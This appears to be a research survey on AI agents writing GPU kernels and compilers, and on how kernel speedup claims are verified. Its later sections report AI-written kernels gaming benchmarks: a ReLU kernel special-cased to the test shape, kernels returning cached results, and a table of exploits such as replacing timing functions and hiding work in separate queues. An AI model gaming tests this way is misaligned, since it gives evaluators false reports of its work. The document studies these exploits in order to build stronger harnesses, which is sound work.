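Some of Meta's negative results are more surprising. Barber (2026), an engineer at the company, reports in the blog post *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* that giving the agents a collection of reference knowledge lowered the speedup by 25 to 31% for the same optimization time. Starting them from expert-written strategies worked less well than giving them only the instruction in the post's title. These results fit the earlier finding at Amazon that required reading didn't help agents on NVIDIA's chips.

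Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a Compiler*, tested a more direct way to replace the compiler. Triton is a language for writing kernels, and its compiler normally chooses the instructions, divides the work among threads and decides how data moves. The researchers gave the Triton source code to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and had it write the PTX itself, for fixed input sizes and a particular GPU. The model then revised its code in the usual loop of tests and timings. The researchers compared its code with Triton's own output after autotuning.

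The results ranged from 0.83 to 3.34 times Triton's speed. Simple operations such as ReLU ran within about 1% of Triton's speed. A 16-bit matrix multiplication on an H100 was the slowest relative to Triton, at 0.83x, although an 8-bit version on the same chip reached 1.61x. The 3.34x result came from a multiplication by one-bit weights. The AI-written code unpacked these bits directly into the inputs of the chip's matrix units, a transformation that Triton's compiler doesn't perform.

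To test whether the model was translating the code itself, the researchers gave it a kernel named ReLU with comments specifying a different function, GELU. The model translated what the code did, regardless of the name and comments.

This kind of compilation is expensive and not very repeatable. Simple kernels generally cost less than $1.50 in model calls, while matrix multiplications and convolutions cost roughly $5 to $12. Triton, by comparison, compiles a kernel in milliseconds. Five runs on the same FlashAttention kernel gave speedups between 1.08x and 1.37x. The method also depends on very recent models. In a matrix-multiplication test with the same budget, GPT-5.4 reached only 0.73x, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model to match Triton.

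### Do agents still need a compiler?

The blogger maderix, in *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, makes the simplest case for dropping the compiler: an AI system can write CUDA from a description of the operation and the chip. One piece of evidence is KernelEvolve, which raised the throughput of Meta's ad models by 60% on NVIDIA GPUs. But so far, agents have taken over only the higher-level part of the compiler's work. CUDA code still has to pass through NVCC, and even the PTX in the experiment by Costa and colleagues goes through NVIDIA's assembler, which makes the final register assignments.

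Sul and Ré (2026) draw on their own work in *Retire the Abstractions* to make a narrower prediction, that specialized CUDA languages will be retired within about a year. They helped develop ThunderKittens, a library that hides some of the GPU's details from people who write kernels. In 2025 they needed a layer like this to write a megakernel, and still spent a couple of months on deadlocks and other bugs. In 2026 they built another with agents and without the layer. They argue that people needed the layer to keep track of the complexity, and that agents can now do that.

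The developers of TVM, an open-source compiler for machine learning, draw a different conclusion. In a post of November 3, 2026, which Barber quotes, they accept that agents may handle the low-level details, but they want to keep a small, stable compiler layer that everyone shares. Optimizing a kernel is a search, and every attempt uses tokens and machine time. Without shared tools, each team's agents would have to build their own tools for analyzing and checking kernels. With a common IR, developers can build a checker once and use it to reject faulty kernels before they use any GPU time.

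The TVM developers have built checkers for memory access and synchronization, and have defined their IR in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In their view, "we may no longer need a compiler that actually compiles anything", but agents would still need the infrastructure to understand and verify programs. Their new compiler layer, TIRx, reflects this view. According to Apache TVM's *Overview*, it leaves the coordination of a kernel in the source code, where an agent can change it. Barber adds that, by design, TIRx avoids optimizations based on general rules.

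The main objection is that an IR limits what an agent can write. Together AI's researchers gave their agents an extended version of PyTorch's IR and found that it couldn't express some useful optimizations. Agents with the full source code spent about 20% of their time reading it but could reach higher speeds.

*CAKE* (2026) describes a compromise in which developers extend the compiler's IR as the agent's needs change. If the agent can't express a design, they treat this as a missing feature in the IR. The agent's kernels for a new type of attention ran 2.05 times as fast as the official implementation, on average over six input sizes. This shows that an agent can write fast code using an IR, at least when someone keeps extending it.

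Verification seems to be the strongest argument for a shared layer, and some of the best evidence comes from the experiment that bypassed Triton's compiler. Costa and colleagues also ran their system with Volta, a tool that can prove two PTX programs equivalent, and accepted only kernels that passed. With that requirement, the 16-bit matrix multiplication on a B200 fell from 1.03 to 0.24 times Triton's speed, and FlashAttention fell from 1.37 to 0.78, because Volta didn't support many of the instructions that made the kernels fast.

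After the researchers extended Volta, it could verify the unrestricted versions of 10 of the 12 common kernels and 6 of 10 from recent papers. The extension increased the code users have to trust from 42,000 to 60,000 lines. It would make little sense for every team to repeat that work.

Sul and Ré concede much of this. They note that ten teams sharing one library all test the same code, but would each have their own bugs if they wrote separate megakernels. Sul and Ré also kept their reference implementations and error tolerances when they deleted the layer, and they knew the field well enough to notice when something looked wrong. Their experience suggests that experts can do without some programming layers, but it gives no reason to drop shared checking.

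### Improving the compiler itself

A CompileIQ control file applies to one kernel or workload, and AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention edits applied to one model configuration. If an AI system instead improves the compiler's general rules, the change can benefit every program compiled with the new version, without a new search for each one.

Google's engineers have also used AlphaEvolve to search for better compiler rules. Their slides, published by LLVM (2025), describe the same search loop used for kernels, applied to compiler rules written as C++ code. LLVM is a widely used compiler framework for languages such as C and C++, and both XLA and Triton use it to generate GPU code. The pilot project looked for a better rule for inlining, which copies a function's code into the place that calls it. The project aimed to make programs smaller, not to speed up training. *Magellan* (2026) extends the approach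 to other rules in LLVM and XLA, including LLVM's register allocation.

In *AI-PROPELLER*, Ananda, Gupta and Grossman (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to Propeller, a Google tool that rearranges the machine code of finished programs to make them run faster. Propeller had worked within one function at a time, and the new layout rules arrange code across functions. A better layout could speed up a search engine or a database as easily as software that supports AI, so the people who make such a change may not have any AI program in mind.

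Improvements to a compiler made for AI have a narrower effect, but they still benefit more than one kernel. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes PassNet, whose developers argue that language models should write compiler passes instead of single kernels. A pass is one step in which a compiler transforms a program. PassNet targets the many uncommon chains of operations that PyTorch's compiler fuses poorly and that no specialist would think worth writing a separate kernel for.

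Wide reach also makes mistakes more harmful, since a faulty pass can break programs its author has never seen. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) tests a demanding safeguard on a C compiler that comes with a mathematical proof of correctness. Agents tried to improve the compiler in 24-hour campaigns, and they had to prove any new transformation correct. GPT-6 Astra produced 106 variants that passed the full build, including the proofs. Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, adjusted existing rules but added no new proven pass to its final version.

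Even a deliberate and correct compiler change can cause trouble. Triton's compiler used to replace a multiplication followed by an addition with a single fused instruction. This is faster but rounds once instead of twice, so the result can differ slightly. Barber recounts that OpenAI removed this replacement to make the compiler more predictable, and added the fused instruction by hand to its own kernels that had relied on it, but not to other people's. When an OpenAI engineer mentioned at a Triton conference that the change was already in the public version, some people in the audience hurriedly searched their own code.

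## The AI CUDA Engineer and its withdrawn speedups

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced that its automated kernel search, the AI CUDA Engineer, could make common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. Within a day, outside users tried the kernels and could not reproduce the largest speedups. Sakana apologized, and that September it published a new paper with much smaller gains.

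### The system and its claims

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with four stages. A language model first rewrote a PyTorch module as a plain function that takes the weights as inputs. A model then translated the function into CUDA, with the usual feedback on errors. The third stage was an evolutionary search with ten rounds of four candidates. Each prompt included up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, so that the model could infer what made the later ones faster. Finally, the system stored its kernels in an archive and used them as examples for similar tasks. The system handled only the forward pass, and each kernel cost about $15 in model calls and took less than two hours.

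Sakana claimed speedups "as high as 10—100x" over both plain and compiled PyTorch (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*). For projects that already used CUDA kernels, it claimed up to 5x (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The project page by Lange and colleagues listed speedups of 381x on instance normalization, which rescales each channel of each input, and 147x on multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

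The same page listed a far smaller median speedup of 1.34x over all 250 KernelBench tasks, and 1.52x over the 186 tasks on which the new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch.

### How a kernel passed without doing the work

One kernel with a claimed 150x speedup actually ran about three times slower than the baseline. It was probably the triangular multiplication kernel, the only one with a headline speedup close to 150x.

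Simple arithmetic could have raised doubts about the 147x speedup. In the product of two lower triangular matrices, the entry in row i and column j needs only i − j + 1 multiplications, and the entries above the diagonal need none. The total is about n³/6, compared with n³ for full matrices, so a kernel that skips all the zeros can cut the arithmetic by a factor of about 6. A 147x speedup in the same number format would then require a baseline running at only about 4% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate. But Sakana wrote in its own report that matrix multiplication is hard to improve because the existing libraries are already highly optimized.

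The kernel passed because of the way the evaluation harness used memory. In simplified form, the faulty sequence was:

```
expected = copy(reference(x))    # the original result's memory is now free
output   = candidate(x)          # may get that same memory, not cleared
correct  = (output == expected)  # true even if the candidate wrote nothing
```

PyTorch keeps memory that a program has finished with and reuses it without erasing it. When the candidate allocated memory for its output, it could get the block that still held the reference's answer. If the correct output is 2, 4, 6, 8 and the candidate writes only the 2 to that block, the other three numbers are already there, so the check passes. The kernel also looks very fast because it has skipped most of the work.

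Running the candidate before the reference exposed the problem. A correct kernel passes in either order, but the faulty kernels failed when they ran first because the reference had not yet left an answer in memory for them to return. They returned whatever else was there. Only the order had changed, so the failures could not be due to causes such as rounding error.

### A bug or an exploit?

Clark described the failure as reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. Sakana also wrote that the system had found a "memory exploit". Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), a page of collected posts, includes a different view from a commentator with the handle kyo_takano, who attributed the failure to an unintended defect in the harness. By this account, the harness treated matching outputs as proof of matching calculations, so it accepted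 an earlier result.

The second description correctly places the fault in the harness, which people wrote. The harness could pass any kernel that failed to fill its output, including one with an ordinary indexing mistake. A kernel could therefore pass without a model noticing the flaw, and there is no evidence in Sakana's statement and reports that a model did notice it.

The search amplifies the bug's effect because it keeps the fastest kernel that passes, and a kernel that skips its work is very fast. If 1% of candidates pass this way by accident, the chance that at least one of 40 does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, and that candidate will usually win. The search may then show it to the model as an example, so later candidates can skip the same work. Sakana later wrote that the exploit had worked in "a small percentage of cases", but a small percentage of the candidates could still account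 for many of the record speedups.

The commentator also thought the defect could be detected only after the fact. This seems too generous, given how implausible the triangular result was. On the same page, the AI researcher Shane Gu complained that Sakana had published without running even obvious tests.

Six days before the launch, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had also described many limitations of the benchmark, KernelBench. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had removed or changed the weaker tasks for its own tests. Lange and colleagues mention this in their February report but used the tasks unchanged so they could compare their results with KernelBench's.

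### What Sakana withdrew and what it revised

In a statement that Scrapbox dates to February 22, Sakana credited a user called main_horse with finding the problem. It wrote that the flaw had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana said it had since strengthened the harness and would revise the paper and its results, and it apologized to readers for the oversight.

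Sakana's understanding of the problem may have changed in stages. Before adding the apology to his article, Halfacree had reported that Sakana threw out some early results because the system had reused output from a previous PyTorch run.

The statement did not list the numbers Sakana was withdrawing, so readers have to identify them by comparing the later versions with the original claims. Sakana revised the February report and later replaced the text of its launch page. By August 2026, that page showed only the title and abstract of the September paper by Lange and colleagues.

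| Original claim | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| 10 to 100x on common operations | The launch page no longer gives any speedup figures |
| 381x on instance normalization | A chart in the revised report shows 4.13x, but the project page still gave 381x in November 2025 |
| 147x on triangular multiplication | The revised report reaches about 4.5x at best and is slower than PyTorch in several settings, but the project page still gave 147x in November 2025 |
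| About 57x on diagonal multiplication | The revised report keeps it, but the September paper lists the task as flawed |
| Median of 1.34x over all tasks | The revised report keeps it |

In the revised report, Lange and colleagues also kept their claimed speedup of at least 50x for fused 3D convolutions. They wrote that they had checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial code. These checks could not catch the remaining problem, because some of the tasks themselves were flawed.

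### Correct answers to flawed tasks

The September paper by Lange and colleagues includes two kernels with large speedups that did not depend on leftover memory. One multiplies a diagonal matrix by a full one. The PyTorch reference builds the whole diagonal matrix, zeros included, and runs a standard multiplication, which takes about 2n³ operations. The new kernel multiplies each row by its diagonal entry, which takes n² operations. It is correct and 51 times as fast as the reference. But a competent programmer could also write the efficient version in PyTorch, and so would gain far less than 51x from the kernel.

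The other kernel had a speedup of 124x. Its task runs a 3D convolution, averages the result over all channels, and then applies softmax across the channels. After the averaging there is only one channel left, and softmax of a single value z is always

$$\frac{e^z}{e^z} = 1$$

The kernel uses 1. Its source code still contains the loops for the convolution, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them. Lange and colleagues call this cheating. The output is nevertheless correct for every input of that shape, because the task itself discards the result of a long calculation.

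Lange and colleagues looked for such tasks using criteria inspired by METR's. They removed tasks whose outputs were all close to zero, hardly varied, or hardly depended on the input. They also asked Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model, to identify references that were inefficient or did redundant work. Their lists contain 88 of the 200 KernelBench tasks they examined. METR had found problems in about 40 tasks.

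They then measured how much the flawed tasks affected the average speedup, using their new search system rather than the February kernels. The average was 3.13x over all 200 tasks and 1.49x without the flawed ones. If both numbers are simple means, the flawed tasks averaged about 5.2x. The filter may be somewhat too strict, because a language model judged which references were inefficient, and some gains over a poor reference could still be useful. But more than half of the apparent gain in the first average depended on tasks that Sakana no longer trusted.

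### The new search and robust-kbench

The September system still starts by translating PyTorch into CUDA and feeding back errors. In each of ten rounds, a mix of language models proposes eight kernels. Three more language-model prompts, called verifiers, check for compilation, memory and numerical errors. Each verifier votes on every kernel, and the four kernels with the most votes are tested and timed on H100 GPUs. A round takes about nine minutes, so the search takes about an hour and a half on four GPUs. It costs roughly $5 per kernel.

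Lange and colleagues gave another model a set of kernels with known faults and had it repeatedly rewrite the verifier prompts in response to the verifiers' mistakes. The verifiers then reached 82% accuracy for compilation, 80% for memory access and 73% for numerical correctness, compared with 50% for guessing. Each figure comes from only 30 kernels, so 73% means about 22 correct judgments, with a 95% interval from roughly 55% to 86%.

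Verifiers can save GPU time even when they make mistakes. With them, the share of valid forward-pass kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. A kernel still has to pass the tests on the chip, so a verifier's mistake wastes a test or discards a good candidate but does not by itself cause a wrong kernel to be accepted. The accuracy figures cover ordinary errors, not kernels that exploit the test harness.

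The main safeguard is a new benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several input sizes, random seeds and ways of setting the initial weights, and allows an error of only 0.00001. This makes it harder for a kernel to pass by returning a constant or working for only one input size. The tasks come from a small image classifier, the ResNet-18 image model and Meta's Llama language models, and some cover the backward pass.

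The best forward-pass speedup in the paper's main results was about 2.5x. Speedups on the backward pass were smaller, from 0.97x to 1.20x over plain PyTorch on an H100. A Llama feedforward block, which consists mostly of matrix multiplications, showed no gain. Some kernels lost their advantage on input sizes that the search had not used. The speedup for a ResNet block fell from 2.49x on an H100 to 1.34x on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU.

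The larger speedups reported in an appendix depend heavily on the baseline. The kernel for layer normalization, a step that rescales the numbers in a layer, ran 12.52 times as fast as plain PyTorch on an H100, but only 0.18 times as fast as PyTorch's compiled version. The kernel for cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error in training, ran 24.87 times as fast as the compiled version, but only 0.91 times as fast as plain PyTorch. Neither kernel beat the faster of the two PyTorch versions, which is the one a sensible user would have picked.

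### Reported speedups as a basis for rules

If a regulator had required approval for any kernel with a reported speedup above 10x, the rule would have covered the kernel with a claimed 150x speedup in February 2025. That kernel actually ran at about a third of the baseline's speed, so the reported speedup was too high by a factor of about 450. The rule would not have covered a real 10% speedup in an attention kernel, like the one NVIDIA's AVO agent later found, even though a company might use that kernel in every training run.

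An error this large can happen without any intent to deceive. A faulty test harness can make some kernels look faster than they are and others slower, but a search for the fastest kernel keeps the ones that look too fast. The more candidates it tries, the more chances it has to find such a kernel. A regulator therefore can't assume that errors in reported gains will average out across developers, or that honest developers will report accurate numbers.

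The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. For the cross-entropy kernel, a developer could truthfully report 0.91x to avoid the 10x rule or 24.87x to attract publicity. The rule would have to specify the baseline, the input sizes and the chip for its threshold to have a clear meaning.

Outside users caught Sakana's error quickly because Sakana had released its kernels and they could run the code. Outsiders could not do this with a company that keeps its kernels private, so a regulator would need access to the kernel, the reference implementation and the test inputs. Published claims are a poor substitute because Sakana's project page still showed the 381x and 147x figures nine months after the launch.

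## How kernel speedups are checked

A speedup is a ratio of two running times, and both depend on how they are measured. A claim that one kernel is three times as fast as another is clear only if it includes the chip, the baseline, the input sizes, the permitted rounding error, the memory use and the timing method. A claim about a set of kernels must also include the averaging method. Changing one of these can change the reported speedup tenfold, even when the kernel stays the same.

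### What a speedup claim has to specify

The choice of baseline often affects the reported speedup the most. On a B200, the mixture-of-experts kernel by Luo and colleagues ran 92.68 times as fast as the PyTorch reference. But FlashInfer, the expert-built library, ran 47.08 times as fast as the same reference, so the new kernel was only about twice as fast as code that was already available. The benchmark in *FastKernels* (2026) avoids this problem by timing new kernels against the ones that ship with widely used software for running models.

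Input sizes can matter almost as much. Another kernel by Luo and colleagues picks the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens in a text. When a text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, the kernel can keep them all without computing any scores, while the PyTorch reference still computes every one. This shortcut applied to 69 of the 128 test inputs, and on those the kernel was 477 to 5,366 times as fast as PyTorch. On the longer inputs it was 107 to 756 times as fast, so the overall figure of 1,101x is of little use to a company that mostly handles long texts.

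Arithmetic with fewer bits is faster but less exact, so the permitted rounding error determines which shortcuts count as correct. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes another kernel-writing system, cut the permitted error on KernelBench from 0.01 to 0.0001 to reflect production needs. A kernel that rounds too heavily could pass the looser test and fail the stricter one. The paper also increased the warm-up runs from 1 to 32 and the timed runs from 10 to 128, which makes the timings less noisy.

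Evaluation harnesses often lock the GPU's clock speed and clear its cache before each timed run. This makes timings repeatable, but it doesn't always match how a kernel runs in practice. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an AI-written kernel for one layer of an image model that was clearly faster than the original when timed alone but made the whole model slower. In the isolated test, the layer had to load its inputs from slow memory. Inside the model, the previous layer had just produced those inputs, so they were still in the cache, and the new kernel's way of reading memory no longer helped.

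### Averages and fast_p

KernelBench divides its 250 problems into three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 whole models. Its harness tests each kernel on random inputs of a fixed shape. *KernelBench* (2025) combines correctness and speed in a measure called fast_p, the share of N tasks on which the kernel is both correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch:

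$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \text{ and } \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

Suppose a system writes three correct kernels with speedups of 0.5x, 0.8x and 20x. Only one of them beats PyTorch, so fast_1 is 1/3. The two usual averages are

$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{0.5 + 0.8 + 20}{3} = 7.1, \qquad \text{geometric mean} = \sqrt[3]{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 20} = 2$$

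The geometric mean is less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to one very large speedup, and in it a kernel that doubles the speed cancels out one that halves it. On Level 2 of KernelBench, which consists of chains of operations, Zeng and colleagues' system had an arithmetic mean speedup of 22.2x on an A100 and a geometric mean of 2.7x for the same kernels.

Neither average shows whether a program gets faster. If each of the three baselines takes 10 milliseconds, the new kernels take 20, 12.5 and 0.5 milliseconds. A program that runs each of them once takes 33 milliseconds instead of 30, despite an average speedup of 2x or 7.1x. To predict the effect on a program, a benchmark has to weight each kernel by the time the program spends on it.

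### KernelBench with a stronger baseline and hidden inputs

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on an NVIDIA H200 GPU, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each model wrote five kernels per problem without seeing any test results, and the fastest correct one counted. GPT-5.5 did best under KernelBench's standard rules, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.43x. After the researchers strengthened the baseline and added hidden tests, GPT-5.5 still did best, but its mean fell to 0.88x, which is slower than PyTorch. Under these stricter conditions, no model averaged 1x or more at any of the three levels.

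The new baseline used a setting called TF32. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have Tensor Cores, special units for multiplying matrices, but PyTorch doesn't use them for 32-bit numbers by default. One line of code turns on TF32, which rounds the numbers slightly and sends the work to the Tensor Cores. This can make a large matrix multiplication up to eight times as fast. An AI-written kernel could show a large gain over the default baseline just by calling NVIDIA's own matrix library with TF32 on. Turning on TF32 for PyTorch as well made the baseline more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems.

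The hidden tests targeted kernels that exploited the test inputs. KernelBench's random inputs all lay between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input whenever the input had the same shape as in the test, for a reported speedup of 374x. The kernel computed ReLU correctly on other shapes, so testing those would not have exposed it. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the shape and multiplied the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Most of the kernels that failed did so on the negative inputs.

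Most of the fall in measured speedup came from replacing an unrealistically slow baseline with a stronger one, and less came from hidden tests that caught kernels skipping their work. On Level 2, the stronger baseline cut GPT-5.5's mean speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85x. The hidden tests had a larger effect on single operations, where they alone reduced the mean from 1.37x to 1.17x.

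The 0.88x also depends on the number format. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch already uses Tensor Cores, and GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63x on Level 2. BF16 is common in current AI models, so this result may be more relevant to AI companies. However, the baseline ran its operations one at a time. PyTorch's compiler would have fused many of them and been harder to beat.

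Zhang and colleagues also measured memory use, which KernelBench does not. A kernel that runs twice as fast but uses three times the memory can crash a program already near its memory limit. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. GPT-5.5 saved memory on 82% of single operations but on only 36% of whole models.

The main limitation is that the models got no feedback, such as compiler errors, wrong outputs or timings, so the test is weak evidence about agents that spend hours revising a kernel. METR had made a related point in its 2025 critique of KernelBench, where it gave models many attempts and kept the best. According to Zhang and colleagues, this showed how much the results depend on the computing the evaluator is willing to pay for. A low score can mean that the model had too few attempts.

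Feedback would also reveal some of what the hidden tests check. If an agent learns that its kernel failed on negative inputs, it can add a special case for them without fixing the underlying fault.

### Scoring against the hardware's limit

A software baseline changes whenever someone improves the software, but a chip's peak speed stays the same. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, the NVIDIA benchmark that CompoundingKernel targeted, therefore estimate the shortest time in which the chip could do each task. This limit, which they call the speed of light, or SOL, is the larger of the task's arithmetic time and its memory time at the chip's peak rates. A kernel's score depends on its own time T_k, the baseline's time T_b and the limit T_SOL:

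$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{SOL}}{(T_k - T_{SOL}) + (T_b - T_{SOL})}$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1, and an incorrect one scores 0. Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the new kernel takes 75, a speedup of 1.33x. If the limit is 50 microseconds, the kernel scores 50/(25 + 50) = 0.67. If the limit is 10 microseconds, it scores only 90/(65 + 90) = 0.58, because much more improvement is possible.

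Lin and colleagues ran their own agents on all 235 problems and found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the limit. A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time possible on the chip, so speedup over a slow reference is a poor guide to how much faster a kernel could still become.

The score still depends partly on software, because NVIDIA can replace the baseline with a faster one. If a new baseline takes 75 microseconds, the example kernel's score drops to 0.5, even though its code hasn't changed.

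A kernel that seems to run faster than the chip's limit has probably skipped some work, so NVIDIA's harness reports it for review. These reports can be false alarms, because the limit is calculated on the assumption that the new kernel does the same arithmetic as the reference.

*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. The reference program recalculates a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix five times. A better algorithm combines the steps in smaller 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and updates the large one only twice. Some AI-written kernels that changed the algorithm ran faster than the supposed limit and scored above 1 or below 0. A kernel that beats the limit therefore needs a closer look, but it may be correct.

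### Exploits and countermeasures

The Sakana kernels passed their checks because of leftover data in memory, and later agents have found many other ways to make kernels look faster than they are. Lin and colleagues' checks rejected 589 (14.5%) of their agents' submissions. The table groups the exploits by how they work.

| Exploit | How the kernel appears fast | Countermeasure in NVIDIA's harness |
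|---|---|---|
| Cached results | It computes the answer once, stores it, and returns the stored copy during the timed runs | Copy the inputs to new memory addresses before each run, and test with several sets of random inputs |
| Deferred computation | It returns a placeholder and does the calculation only when the harness checks the answer, after timing has ended | Accept only ordinary, fully computed outputs |
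| Hidden parallel work | It runs the calculation in a separate queue or thread that the timer does not cover | Forbid extra queues, count the threads, and wait for all work to finish |
| Interference with timing | It replaces the timing function with one that reports a shorter time | Check before and after the run that the original timing functions are still in place |
| Lower precision | It computes with 16-bit numbers and converts the result back to 32 bits | Tighten the permitted error |

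Lower precision was the most common problem, with 259 cases, followed by interference with timing, with 134. These counts exclude any cases that the checks missed. A language model also reads every submission for patterns that automatic tests can miss, and a person reviews any kernel that might become a new baseline. Some submissions contained machine code that had already been compiled, which reviewers can't assess by reading the source code.

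Whether lower precision is cheating depends on the task. NVIDIA allows it if the input and output formats match and the result stays within a tight error limit. The TF32 baseline in Zhang and colleagues' test, which they consider the more realistic choice, also rounds 32-bit numbers to gain speed. In a fair comparison, the new kernel and the baseline must meet the same standard of accuracy.

Countermeasures can also exclude legitimate kernels. Some programs use several queues to run independent steps at the same time, but NVIDIA's harness forbids this because it can't reliably distinguish these programs from ones that hide work. Lin and colleagues accept this restriction because the largest kernels usually gain little from extra queues.

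Luo and colleagues found that agents in their own project had exploited cached results. The FlashInfer benchmark placed its inputs at the same memory addresses in every run, and the agents wrote a kernel that recognized the addresses and returned its earlier answer. This produced apparent speedups of more than 1,000x on the mixture-of-experts layer. The researchers then instructed each agent not to use such caches, and required separate timings for the first and later runs if a kernel had a legitimate reason to store results. Using new addresses for every run, as NVIDIA's harness does, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

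A large speedup is a reason to check a kernel, but it doesn't prove cheating by itself. The token-picking kernel from the same project also has a speedup of over 1,000x, and Luo and colleagues present it as genuine. Its baseline was so slow that FlashInfer's version was 52 times as fast.

### Comparisons with kernels that companies already use

Beating PyTorch is not enough for a company that already runs expert-written kernels. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from records of real work on more than 10,000 of Alibaba's accelerators. It contains 30 operations with 440 input shapes, and each operation's weight depends on its share of computing time. Five operations make up about 64% of the total weight, and one type of attention alone makes up 36%.

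Yang and colleagues tested six coding agents on one of Alibaba's non-NVIDIA chips, which they don't name. The agents had to write in FlyDSL, a kernel language almost absent from their training data. None matched the company's existing kernels overall. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, with a median of 0.99 times the speed of those kernels, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.85. The others ranged from 0.12 to 0.33.

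A median of 0.99 means that Opus roughly matched or beat the existing kernel on about half of the operations for which it had a correct one. Its kernels used memory bandwidth fairly well but were very slow on operations limited by arithmetic, which take up most of the computing time. So when weighted by computing time, they reached 5.9% of the hardware's limit, compared with 10.7% for GPT-5.5.

Yang and colleagues also found that an agent could pass the correctness test without writing a kernel. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3.7-Max, passed on 84.8% of shapes, but its code spent only 43.8% of its running time in FlyDSL. Much of the rest went to PyTorch functions or existing vendor kernels that the agent had called instead.

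#### Stronger results from longer searches

The same researchers then gave two of the models a longer process, with repeated profiling, a library of reference kernels and fresh starts when the search stalled. They tested it on three operations with one input shape each. All six resulting kernels were faster than Alibaba's existing ones, by 6% to 31%. On one attention operation, Opus's kernel went from 0.78 to 1.17 times the speed of the existing one.

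This is a small case study, with a single timed run per kernel. The agents also had an advantage because they could tune a kernel for one shape, while Alibaba's kernels have to handle many. On the attention shape in the test, the existing kernel reached only about 36% of the hardware's limit, which left room for a specialized kernel to run faster. In another case, the agent started from an existing expert kernel for nearly the same operation.

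D2K-Bench, from October 2026, gives broader evidence. Li and colleagues chose 26 tasks from widely used software, each with an expert kernel as a reference. Five models wrote kernels for NVIDIA's B200 GPU, with up to 350 turns per task to compile, test and profile their code. In a second run, the models also got a written explanation of the expert's design, but not the expert's code. The table shows the speed of the models' kernels relative to the experts', calculated from the published scores.

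| Model | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.15x | 1.43x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59x | 0.99x |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56x | 0.86x |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.51x | 0.58x |
| Kimi K3 | 0.50x | 0.59x |

The figures for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 include a fixed penalty for tasks on which they produced no correct kernel. Only GPT-6 Astra beat the experts on average without help. The speedups look much larger when PyTorch is the baseline. Astra's kernels were about 48 times as fast as the PyTorch references, and the experts' were about 42 times as fast.

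#### Why both kinds of evidence can be right

CompoundingKernel's first places on NVIDIA's leaderboard, with a 4.40x speedup, are compatible with the Alibaba result, partly because of the baselines used to measure the speedup. According to Lin and colleagues, agents wrote NVIDIA's baselines and could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages. A kernel can run several times faster than that code and still be slower than the specialized kernel a company already uses.

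Luo and colleagues report a 1.71x speedup over FlashInfer's expert-written code in a 2026 contest. The organizers emailed them this result. The list of prizewinners doesn't confirm it, because rules related to US export controls kept the team off the list.

The amount of search also matters. In Alibaba's case study, a longer search process turned kernels that were slower than the existing ones into faster ones, using the same chip, language and model. The choice of model matters too. In D2K-Bench, all five models had the same tools and number of turns, but only the strongest beat the experts. The other four fell short, much like the agents in Alibaba's main test.

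The unfamiliar chip and language probably lowered the scores in Alibaba's test too. Yang and colleagues chose FlyDSL to see whether the agents could learn something new. They did not repeat the test in a familiar language, so the size of this effect is unknown.

For a company with expert kernels, the 6% to 43% gains over such kernels in these two studies are a better guide than the leaderboard's 4.40x speedup. These gains came only from long searches, and most models in D2K-Bench did not achieve them.

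## From a faster kernel to a cheaper training run

A kernel that beats the expert version by 6% or even 43% shortens a training run by much less, because the run also spends time in many other kernels, in moving data between chips and in waiting. Amdahl's law, which goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the saving. If a kernel takes a fraction f of a run's time T and becomes s times as fast, the new time is

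$$T' = T\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{s}\right)$$

so the share of the run's time saved is

$$\frac{T - T'}{T} = f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

The bracket is always less than 1, so the saving can never exceed f, however fast the kernel becomes.

| Kernel's share of the run | Saving at 1.1x | At 2x | At 10x | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
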